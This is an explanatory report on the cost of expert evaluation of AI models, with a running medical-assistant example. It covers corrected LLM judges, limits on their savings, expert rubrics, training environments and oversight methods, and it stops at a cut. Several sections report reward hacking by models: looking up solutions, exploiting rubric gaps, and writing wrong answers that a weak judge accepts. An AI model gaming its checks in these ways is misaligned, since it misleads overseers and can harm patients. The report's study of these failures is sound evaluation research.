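When the judge costs five cents and the physician costs $25, the last fraction is almost 1, so the judge stops being useful when its error reaches the expert variance. In the running example, this happens when the judge disagrees with physicians on 21% of answers.

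Even with 79% agreement, the judge is useless here because its average squared error of 0.21 is the same as that of a program that gives every answer a score of 0.7 without reading it. The judge would need a lower error than that program to add any information.

The threshold also depends on the model being tested. If the assistant improves until physicians pass 90% of its answers, the expert variance falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The same judge, still wrong on 10% of answers, no longer meets the threshold. Giving its scores a lower weight would recover only a small part of the benefit.

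A developer might accept a biased judge anyway if little depends on the score. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which provides a way to calculate how many human labels a target precision requires, allows for replacing people entirely where the criterion is well defined and mistakes do little harm. It keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health, and the same standard should apply to a medical assistant.

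### Sending harder answers to experts more often

A developer can also send physicians more of the answers that the judge probably got wrong, as in routing. The optimal rule makes an answer's chance of going to an expert proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a threshold above which every answer goes to an expert.

Each correction then has to be weighted by the inverse of the answer's chance of going to a physician. If that chance was 10%, the gap between the physician's score and the judge's counts ten times. Without this weighting, difficult answers would count too much and the correction would be too large.

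Suppose the judge is wrong on 2% of the easy half of the answers and 18% of the hard half, which is still 10% overall. Because the judge is nine times as likely to be wrong on a hard answer, physicians should review hard answers three times as often, checking 5.7% of them and 1.9% of the easy ones. The developer then needs about 10,500 answers and 400 physician judgments, and the cost falls from $13,000 to about $10,500.

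The corrected score can become much less precise when the judge is confident but wrong. An easy answer has a 1.9% chance of going to a physician, so each mistake a physician finds there counts about 52 times. A few of these mistakes can make the score swing widely, although it stays unbiased. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the loss of precision is modest as long as the error estimates aren't overconfident on answers the judge gets wrong.

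### Results on real data and the problem of starting without labels

The best result came from estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's in Arena data. Sending harder comparisons to the strong rater more often achieved a typical error of 5 percentage points with only about 40% of the budget that using the strong rater alone required. But the strong rater was also a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each pair, and the weak rater was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. Two language models probably resemble each other more than either resembles a physician, so a 60% saving is optimistic for expert work.

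On three other datasets with human labels, both the random and the targeted versions improved on human labels alone. The gains were substantial for checking an image classifier but small for checking whether summaries were faithful to their source, where the judge was poor. Targeting also added little to a random share on most of the datasets. An ideal version given the judge's actual mistakes often did much better, which showed that the method was limited by how well it could predict which verdicts were wrong.

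The formula for the best share requires the judge's error and the expert variance, which a developer testing a new kind of task can't know until experts have done some grading. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two solutions. In the Arena test, they took the values from comparisons between other models, which worked well. A developer could do something similar with results from an earlier version of its medical assistant.

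The alternative is to have experts grade the first 200 items and estimate the values from those. In the running example, this costs $5,000. These labels provide a fifth of the precision the study needs, but the judge doesn't add to that precision. The other four-fifths cost about $10,400, which brings the total to $15,400 instead of $13,000.

An estimate of the disagreement rate from 200 labels is rough, but it is good enough for setting the share of answers sent to physicians at random. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate could easily be 6% or 14%, and the developer would send 2.8% or 6.3% of answers to physicians instead of 4.3%. Either mistake adds less than 1% to the cost. The targeted version is much more sensitive to estimation errors because it needs an estimate for each answer, so I expect a random share to be safer for a first study.

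### Why a judge saves at most half the labels at the frontier

With the model judge, the 500 physician judgments in the $13,000 plan give the same precision as 1,000 without it. The ratio of these two numbers, here 2, is called the sample efficiency factor. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging.

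The proof has two parts. For pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of expert labels, no unbiased correction beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight, and its factor is at most:

sample efficiency factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the judge's. Grading more answers with the judge brings the developer closer to this ceiling but can't raise it. The second part shows that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with experts no more often than the tested model gives a good answer.

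Suppose an assistant gives 990 good answers in 1,000, and a judge agrees with physicians on 99% of the 1,000. At best, the judge fails all ten bad answers and mistakenly fails ten good ones. The 980 answers it passes are then all good, so nobody needs to check them. But each of the 20 it fails is as likely to be good as bad. The remaining variance is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 per answer, compared with 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 without the judge. The developer therefore still needs about half as many physician labels as it would with no judge.

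Most judges do worse than this best case. The table shows how well a judge with 90% agreement does as the assistant improves, if the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. The figures are for the best weight and unlimited free judging.

| Answers physicians pass | Sample efficiency factor | Physician labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 360 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 420 |
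| 80% | 1.9 | 530 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 800 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the judge passes every bad answer, so its verdicts don't help find them. A developer that keeps the same judge while its assistant improves will therefore save less on each release.

The judge saves even fewer labels when it shares the tested model's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues considered yes-or-no questions on which the judge is right only where the tested model is right too, so whenever the tested model is wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer and marks it correct. The factor is then at most 1.125, which means the judge saves no more than 11% of the labels.

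### Why high agreement can still misrank models

Without correction, a judge that usually agrees with experts can put models in the wrong order. If it agrees on 90% of answers, its score for a model can be up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. A correct ranking of two models is then guaranteed only if they are more than 20 points apart. For models two points apart, agreement has to be above 99%.

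A judge can even rank models in the reverse order of their accuracy. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. With the judge's answers as the key, model A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong. Model B scores only 90, because each of the ten extra questions it gets right is marked wrong.

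High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving either. If physicians pass 95% of answers and a judge fails 5% at random, the two agree on 90.5% of answers and have the same average pass rate, but the judge's verdicts contain no information about which answers are bad. Low agreement can be harmless. In one test, a judge with 60% accuracy whose errors were random preserved the ranking of models almost perfectly.

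With enough expert labels, the correction solves the ranking problem, but each model needs its own labels because a judge's bias can differ from model to model. Comparing ten medical assistants at the running example's precision would cost about $130,000 with the judge, instead of $250,000 with physicians alone.

### What MMLU and MT-Bench showed

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU's exam questions by marking one model's answers against another's. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions and Llama-3 70B on 79%, yet marking against Llama-3's answers gave a badly wrong ranking of the ten best models. With the correction, the sample efficiency factor was often well below 2, and it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B.

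On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 judged the same pairs of chatbot answers, the factor came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. It also stayed below 2 throughout a third test, TruthfulQA, even when the strongest model judged the weakest. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the exact factors are out of date, but the proof holds for any generation of models.

Earlier studies of the correction are consistent with this. Dorner and colleagues report that the gains in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. A 50% gain is still worthwhile when labels cost $25 each, because it would cut the cost of the $25,000 study to about $16,700, plus the small cost of running the judge.

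### Ways around the limit

The limit applies only if the judge is no better at judging than the tested model is at its task. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the ceiling rises to:

highest possible factor = 2 × model's error rate / judge's error rate

In the running example, physicians mark 30% of answers as failing and the judge is wrong on 10%, so the ceiling is 6. If the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails, the actual factor is at most 2.4, so the saving can be small even when the ceiling is high. The exception matters most for small, cheap models, which a developer can test with a much stronger judge. It also covers work that is easier to check than to do. A judge with a physician's list of what a good answer must contain may be more accurate than the assistant, even if both are the same model.

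Another option is to send harder answers to experts more often, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do, instead of sampling purely at random. A judge that is weaker overall than the model it grades could still be stronger on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked this on the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects for one of them and in one subject for the other. Grouping questions by something that predicts the judge's mistakes better than subject does might raise the factor more.

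*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which the choice of the next two models to compare depends on earlier results. A developer can then concentrate human comparisons where they are most useful and still have valid margins of error.

#### Keeping the judge's probabilities

A judge records a pass whether it is 55% or 99% sure that an answer is good. Keeping the probability preserves that difference at almost no cost. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3.1 405B's probabilities on MMLU, the factor rose for every model. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, as expected from their proof for probabilities.

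Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, measured the saving with newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, then estimated how the labels varied with factors such as source or year. Probabilities gave more accurate results than plain labels in all nine comparisons with human correction, but in only five without it.

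One version of the correction also uses the human labels to learn how to adjust the model's output. In that version, using probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% for news sentences and protest reports. For online comments, the reduction ranged from nothing to 6%, depending on the model. For the 500 physician judgments in the running example, a 6% to 12% reduction would save a modest $750 to $1,500, and there is little reason not to use probabilities.

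#### Assuming that the judge's errors are bounded

The limit also covers only unbiased methods. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. They describe the judge by two rates: how often it flags a bad answer, and how often it wrongly flags a good one. These rates connect the judge's verdicts to the true failure rate:

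share flagged = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true failure rate

If the developer knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, it could work out the failure rate from the judge's verdicts alone, and more verdicts would keep improving the estimate. In the running example, 500 physician labels and 11,200 further judge verdicts would then give an estimate as precise as one from about 7,000 physician labels. The factor-of-two limit exists because the developer has to learn the error rates from the same scarce expert labels.

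Shen and colleagues use those labels to calculate a plausible range for each rate, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This keeps a few unlucky labels from making the judge look implausibly good or bad. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. When they grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated separate rates for each group, the error was up to about 30% lower, with the largest gains where human labels were scarcest. A 30% reduction is roughly what 43% more labels would achieve.

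Both tests favoured the judge. In one, a model with 8 billion parameters judged a classifier with half a billion, and in the other, Llama-3.3 70B judged the old and much smaller Alpaca-7B. The tests don't show how much the method would save on a frontier model.

More labels don't remove the bias caused by a wrong range, so an unbiased method eventually becomes more accurate as a study grows. When failures are rare, an accurate false alarm rate matters more than an accurate detection rate. At a failure rate of 5%, an error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate distorts the result 19 times as much as the same error in the detection rate.

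Shen and colleagues suggest carrying over a judge's error rates from a task with many human labels to one with few. For the medical assistant, that could mean using the rates from the previous version. This would save the most money if the rates had stayed the same, but the developer would need new physician labels to check that.

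## Paying experts once for rubrics, tests and environments

Correcting a judge's scores with physicians' verdicts takes new verdicts for every version of a model. A developer can instead pay physicians once to write a rubric for what a good answer must contain, then pay only for a model judge to apply it to each later answer. The UK Government's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives an example from a conversation about diabetes, in which an answer earns 5 points if it "Explains indication for insulin therapy". Simulated tasks with an automatic check of success spread the cost of expert work in the same way.

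### When a rubric pays for itself

A rubric saves money once:

answers graded > cost of the rubric / (expert cost per answer − judge cost per answer)

If physicians cost $25 per answer and a judge costs five cents, the rubric saves $24.95 on each answer. A $29.50 rubric therefore pays for itself by the second answer, and a $1,200 rubric by the 49th.

Most rubrics fit only one question, so they can be reused only on answers to that question, which may come from different models, successive versions of one model or repeated attempts. Suppose the 1,000 answers in the running example respond to 1,000 different questions. At $29.50 each, the rubrics would cost $29,500, more than the $25,000 for physicians to grade the answers directly. But grading a second version of the assistant would add $50 instead of another $25,000. Over four versions, the total would be $29,700 with rubrics and $100,000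 without them.

Having physicians check the judge on 400 answers from each version would add $40,000 and cut the saving from 70% to 30%.

### A clinical study of rubric writing

The $29.50 figure comes from a study by Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. Canvas Medical, a medical records company, funded 20 clinicians to write rubrics for its program Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. The study covers 823 cases, mostly from real consultations. Two clinicians worked on each case separately:

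1. The clinician read the transcript and the patient's history.
2. The clinician compared three to five notes from different versions of the program and picked the best and the worst.
3. The clinician wrote a list of weighted criteria, typically five, starting from either a draft or a blank page.
4. A model judge scored the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

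The clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes per rubric. At $100 an hour, each would cost about $29.50. OpenAI's o3 wrote a rubric for each case from the same material at about two cents per rubric, less than a thousandth of the price.

The clinicians' figure is somewhat low because the study used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics. Dividing the 919 hours by that number gives 34 minutes and $56 per rubric. Nearly half of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created never passed the test in step 4.

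Even so, the rubrics were much cheaper than clinician grading would have been. Shah and colleagues applied them to seven versions of Hyperscribe, each of which wrote ten notes per case, for about 57,600 notes in all. Having a clinician grade every note once at $25 would cost $1.44 million. The 919 hours cost $91,900, and a judge at five cents a score would add about $11,000 for the study's 216,000 scores.

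To see whether the two-cent rubrics could replace the clinicians', Shah and colleagues ranked the ten notes in each case by each rubric's scores. The table gives the median Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Change in this version | Median score | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
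| Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Section-based detection | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Newer models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Switching models to cut costs | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's much less than two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. In the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues attribute part of the change to the notes, because when most notes score about 95%, there is little difference between them to rank and the clinicians' rubrics agree less. They attribute the rest to o3's rubrics ranking the notes better.

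But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed. It is safer to conclude that o3's cheaper rubrics did worse than clinicians' when notes differed a lot in quality, and about as well when the differences were small. So they are a weaker replacement for clinicians' rubrics than the last three rows suggest. However, o3's rubrics did not have to pass the test in step 4, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

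Shah and colleagues acknowledge that two rubrics can produce similar rankings of notes while checking different things. Several of the researchers work for Canvas. The study covers how faithfully a note records a consultation, not whether the treatment was right.

### What larger and harder rubrics cost

Legal rubrics have cost several times as much. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $154,000 on 872 questions about Chinese law. Three legal experts worked on each question in turn and were each paid $44.10 to $73.50 per question, so a reference answer and rubric cost $177 on average. The final test has 649 questions and 12,337 criteria, so each usable question cost at least $237.

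Chen and colleagues dropped some questions because the rubrics didn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. They had three models of different sizes from the same family answer every question, then flagged rubrics that scored a smaller model clearly higher than a larger one or gave all three similar scores. An AI system helped find and repair the faults, and legal experts approved every change. This is a cheap way to find bad rubrics, but it could also flag a sound question on which the larger model actually gives worse advice.

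*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has much longer tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each requiring a report of several pages. For each task, an expert spent 10 to 20 hours writing the request and 15 to 60 criteria, then grading reports from three models. At $100 an hour, the 80 tasks would cost $80,000 to $160,000, not counting the reviewers, who marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Running the test once with o3 costs $12.

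The table shows when each kind of rubric pays for itself if an expert would otherwise charge $25 to grade an answer.

| Rubric for one question | Expert time | Cost | Pays for itself from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues: written by o3 | none | $0.02 | 1st answer |
| Shah and colleagues: clinicians' accepted rubrics | 18 minutes | $29.50 | 2nd answer |
| Shah and colleagues: clinicians' rubrics in use | 34 minutes | $56 | 3rd answer |
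| Chen and colleagues: all 872 questions | – | $177 | 8th answer |
| Chen and colleagues: final 649 questions | – | at least $237 | 10th answer or later |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 to 20 hours | $1,000 to $2,000 | 41st to 81st answer |

Chen and colleagues passed their break-even point in their first round of testing, which used answers from 18 models. The last row overstates the cost of the rubric because its hours also include writing the task and grading three reports.

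HealthBench, the best-known medical collection, is far larger. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Rubrics for 5,000 conversations would cost $147,500 at the clinicians' rate of $29.50 per rubric, or about $880,000 at the legal experts' rate of $177. The actual cost was probably more than $147,500, because HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, twice as many as a typical Hyperscribe rubric.

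Experts can write rubrics by revising a model's draft. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) contains 1,346 professional tasks, most with 15 to 40 criteria. A model drafted each rubric, an expert rewrote it, a second expert reviewed it, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

### What experts do in a training environment

In a reinforcement learning environment, an automatic check replaces the expert's verdict. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. Their example of an environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program where the model must make a table of revenue by region from raw data. The model tries the task many times, a program compares each result with a reference solution, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

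Engineers build most of the software, and people with domain knowledge are most useful for creating the tasks. They choose work that people in the field really do, write the instructions and define what counts as success. In a financial task, for example, someone has to know which growth figures are correct before a program can check them.

The task also has to be the right difficulty. A model learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted the model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of attempts. If the model never succeeds, a second expert can try the task without seeing the solution, to prove that the task is possible.

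The most important job is to stop the model from passing without doing the work. Models have looked up solutions online, and in programming tasks they have found the fix in a later version of the code. After drafting a check, the expert usually has to revise it many times.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
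| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Most of these prices come from interviews rather than invoices. The price of a copied website comes from SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, which also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train its ChatGPT Agent and reuses them for later models. At that price, OpenAI would have spent at least $4 million. A copied product can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy of Slack used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task.

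Reusing a task makes it cheap per attempt, even if it was expensive to create. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each task is attempted 64 times per training run and used in five runs, for a total of 320 attempts. A $2,000 task then costs $6.25 per attempt, while paying an expert $25 per attempt for grading would cost $8,000 in total.

Mechanize also estimates that computing costs $480 per task per run, or $2,400 over the five runs, and argues that a badly made task wastes this money. The company sells environments, so it gains if labs buy expensive tasks. Its estimate depends on a price of $15 per million tokens, and a lab running its own model may pay less. At a tenth of that price, computing for all five runs would cost $240, about the same as the cheapest tasks.

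The companies that supply experts have moved into this market. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Barber and Denain heard that large vendors' main advantage is having enough people to staff a project quickly, though managing experts and checking their work are harder than finding them. Labs are building more environments themselves, to avoid vendors' margins and keep their plans private. Some US vendors sell environments to Chinese labs, but EconoTimes found no separate figure for those sales.

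### Criteria that miss dangerous mistakes

The break-even rule treats a rubric-based verdict as equal to a physician's. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They had o3 answer medical questions, including 500 from HealthBench, and had another model add one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, to each answer. A model judge then scored both versions against the test's own rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

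The two versions most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often a rubric gave the original answer the higher score, counting each tie as half, so guessing would give 50%. The result was 60% for HealthBench and close to 50% for HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11. In one example, multiplying a dose by 100 made no real difference to the score.

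A rubric catches the mistakes its writer expected. Physicians can predict that a chatbot might fail to send someone to hospital, but they can't list every wrong number it might give. The reviewers all agreed that wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds mattered, but the rubrics were especially bad at detecting both.

Farrow and colleagues also checked the answers' claims against web searches. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, this caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong too. A developer that sent every flagged answer to a physician would lose more than half of the saving from automatic grading.

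Some criteria may be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared 1,135 HealthBench Professional criteria with medical guidelines. It found 28 that contradicted the guidelines and 67 that the guidelines didn't cover. A model made most of these comparisons, with an estimated error rate of up to 3%. Contradictions made up only about 2.5% of the criteria, so the 28 need checking by hand.

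### Models trained to satisfy the rubric

Gaps in a rubric do more harm in training than in testing, because training rewards a model for finding them. The reward is usually a weighted sum:

reward = points for criteria met / total points available

Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency has ten criteria worth one point each, and the most important is to tell the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that leaves this out but meets the other nine still scores 90%.

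*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on another set of physicians' criteria, which cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

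Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore the score, so length wasn't the main cause. The problem was visible in the reward before training. Across 300 cases, naming an extra item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can cheaply run the same test on its own rubrics before paying for training.

Grouping the criteria, so that a group earns points only when an answer meets all of its criteria, reduces the damage. In the emergency example, if the ambulance criterion shared a group with three related ones and the rest formed two groups of three, the answer without the ambulance would score 60% instead of 90%. In the experiment, regrouping the original criteria recovered a third of the loss. In a fuller version, a group also earns nothing if the answer gives harmful advice, such as delaying urgent care. This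 raised the physicians' score to 36.8 without lowering the other score, though that is still well below the 54.1 from before training. A model did the regrouping, so it took no extra expert time.

A cheap judge can also credit answers for criteria they don't meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model separately with a weak judge and a strong one, then had three leading models check which criteria the answers met. On medical questions, with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

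The better judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges that could see the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90% of the rubrics' points rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on being correct or avoiding something. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the shares are 76% and 23%.

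More training can make a model worse while its reward keeps rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the score GPT-4o mini gave rose to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 22 points.

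Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly leaving out some criteria at each step. Leaving out about half raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better in both cases, but to find the peak, a developer has to pay for a more trustworthy judge, or for experts, throughout training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

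All three training experiments used rubrics from RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics. They show that training on cheap rubrics is risky, but not whether training on a clinician's rubrics would be less so. Models also supplied nearly all the scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that judges preferred the trained models in general conversation and creative writing, so the training didn't do damage in every domain.

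### Tests that leak or become too easy

A test stops being useful if its questions and answers end up in a model's training data, so Wang and colleagues keep half of *ProfBench* private. The private half costs as much to write as the public half, $40,000 to $80,000 at $100 an hour, and outside researchers can't use it.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. After the switch to newer models, at least a quarter of Hyperscribe's scores were 100%, which leaves little room to measure further progress. One person told Barber and Denain that a lab may discard a task in a training environment once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

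Even before scores reach 100%, a test may be too small to separate the best models. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists the top two models at 75.5% and 73.5% on APEX-Agents, a test of banking, law and consulting tasks built with experts. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the test can't show which model is better.

The cost of a verdict over the rubric's whole life is:

cost per answer = cost of the rubric / answers graded before retirement + judge cost

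If a $1,200 rubric grades only 30 answers before models become too good for it to be useful, each verdict has cost $40.05, and the developer would have spent less by paying physicians $25 per verdict.

### Finding and repairing errors

Experts have to return to their work when someone finds a fault in it. While adapting HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues traced roughly a third of the 67 problems found in review to the original criteria. In one case, a 50-year-old asks which cancer screenings to get. Two criteria give 7 points each for mentioning other health checks and general lifestyle advice, but others in the same rubric deduct points for straying from the question.

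A model can narrow down what physicians need to check. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. Automated auditors flagged 279 of its 1,047 reference answers (26.6%) as likely errors. One possible cause was that GPT-4 had confused haemoglobin with albumin when extracting the numbers. If physician review costs $25 per answer, checking only the flagged answers would cost about $7,000, compared with about $26,000 for all of them, but physicians would miss any errors that the audit missed.

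Rubrics can still save money after such repairs. If physicians rewrote a quarter of the running example's 1,000 rubrics each year at $29.50 per rubric, the annual cost would be $7,375, less than a third of the cost of grading one version by hand.

The cost of a repair also depends on what was wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) explains that, in tests where a model has to apply written rules, a developer can rescore existing answers if only the reference answer or scoring method was wrong. If the question changes, or the original left out a rule the model needed, every model has to answer again. A developer that no longer has access to an older model can't retest it, so it loses the comparison with that model on the corrected question.

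## How cost bears on the choice of oversight method

Besides using rubrics and training environments, people can supervise a model with less expert time by marking each step of an answer, writing principles for a model to apply, or deciding which of two arguing models is right. The table shows what six methods require.

| Method | What the person does | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Grading final answers | reads an answer and gives a verdict | 15 minutes (planned, Japanese medical project) to 109 minutes (recorded, *GDPval*) |
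| Grading each step | marks every step up to the first mistake | about 6 minutes per maths solution, if each step takes 35 seconds |
| Feedback from written principles | writes the principles once | none |
| Critiques | reads an answer and a model's criticism of it, then gives a verdict | up to 10 minutes per court case |
| Debate | reads two models' arguments and picks a side | 9 to 15 minutes |
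| Automatic checks | writes an answer key or a test once | none |

These times come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The debate judges were also deliberately not experts on the questions, because debate is meant to let non-experts evaluate work that only an expert could check alone.

Having experts grade final answers is the default because it needs little preparation and works on almost any task. When developers look for an alternative, it is usually because of the expense, as when OpenAI built an automatic grader for *GDPval*.

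### Grading each step

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning, and feedback on the answer alone rewards that reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested whether feedback on each step works better. OpenAI paid people to read solutions by a version of GPT-4 and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake.

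Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions and kept about 800,000 of them (74%). They don't report how many hours this took. At 35 seconds per step, the time per criterion in the Japanese medical project, the labelling would have taken about 10,600 hours and cost $1.06 million at the running example's price. The actual cost may have been much lower, since many people who can check competition maths charge less than a physician.

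A reward model trained on the step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time on 234 recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, choosing from 100 solutions to each question. A reward model trained on automatic checks of final answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison where both kinds of label covered the same solutions.

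To get more from each label, the team mostly showed people convincing wrong solutions, which the current reward model rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. In a simulation, one label chosen this way was as useful as 2.6 labels chosen at random.

Step labels add little cost when there is no answer key, because a grader has to look for the first mistake anyway and only needs to record where it is. If there is an answer key, a program can grade the final answer for almost nothing, so all the time people spend labeling steps is an added expense.

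In the same project, Lightman and colleagues used their largest reward model to label steps for training smaller ones, because human labels were too expensive for a controlled comparison. About seven months later, a team led by Peiyi Wang released Math-Shepherd, which needs no human step labels. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how often those attempts reach the known answer. This replaces human time with computing, but it still needs an answer key and can credit a bad step that the model later corrects.

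*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how later projects turned to formal tools. For example, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3, a program that checks logical statements, to find errors in individual steps. Formal tools work only where someone can translate a step into logic or code, which is rarely possible for medical advice.

Elsewhere, language models supply the labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a project on models that search for information before answering, the researchers checked a model's step labels on 50 attempts by hand and agreed with 84% of them. Measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, agreement was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage of thought added anything useful. The cheap labels were therefore least reliable on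 reasoning steps, which are also the hardest to check in other ways.

### Feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaced many human judgments with a short list of principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a principle, then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human preference labels about harmlessness. People still supplied the labels about helpfulness.

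Anthropic's researchers wanted the method to extend human supervision using AI, make the model less evasive, make its rules easier to inspect, and let them change those rules without collecting new labels. Avoiding new labels saves time as well as money. If the developer in the running example changed its policy on discussing drug doses, 1,000 new physician judgments would cost $25,000 and take 250 hours of work. With written principles, it could edit a sentence and have GPT-5.4 judge the answers again for about $12.50.

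The saving doesn't add any medical knowledge. A model can apply a rule against unsafe doses only if it knows which doses are unsafe.

Training with a model judge carries the same risk as training on rubrics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The rewards kept rising, but after a while the model's accuracy fell because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could see the decline because they had an answer key that wasn't used in training. Without a key, a developer would again need expert judgments to notice it.

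### Critiques that help a judge

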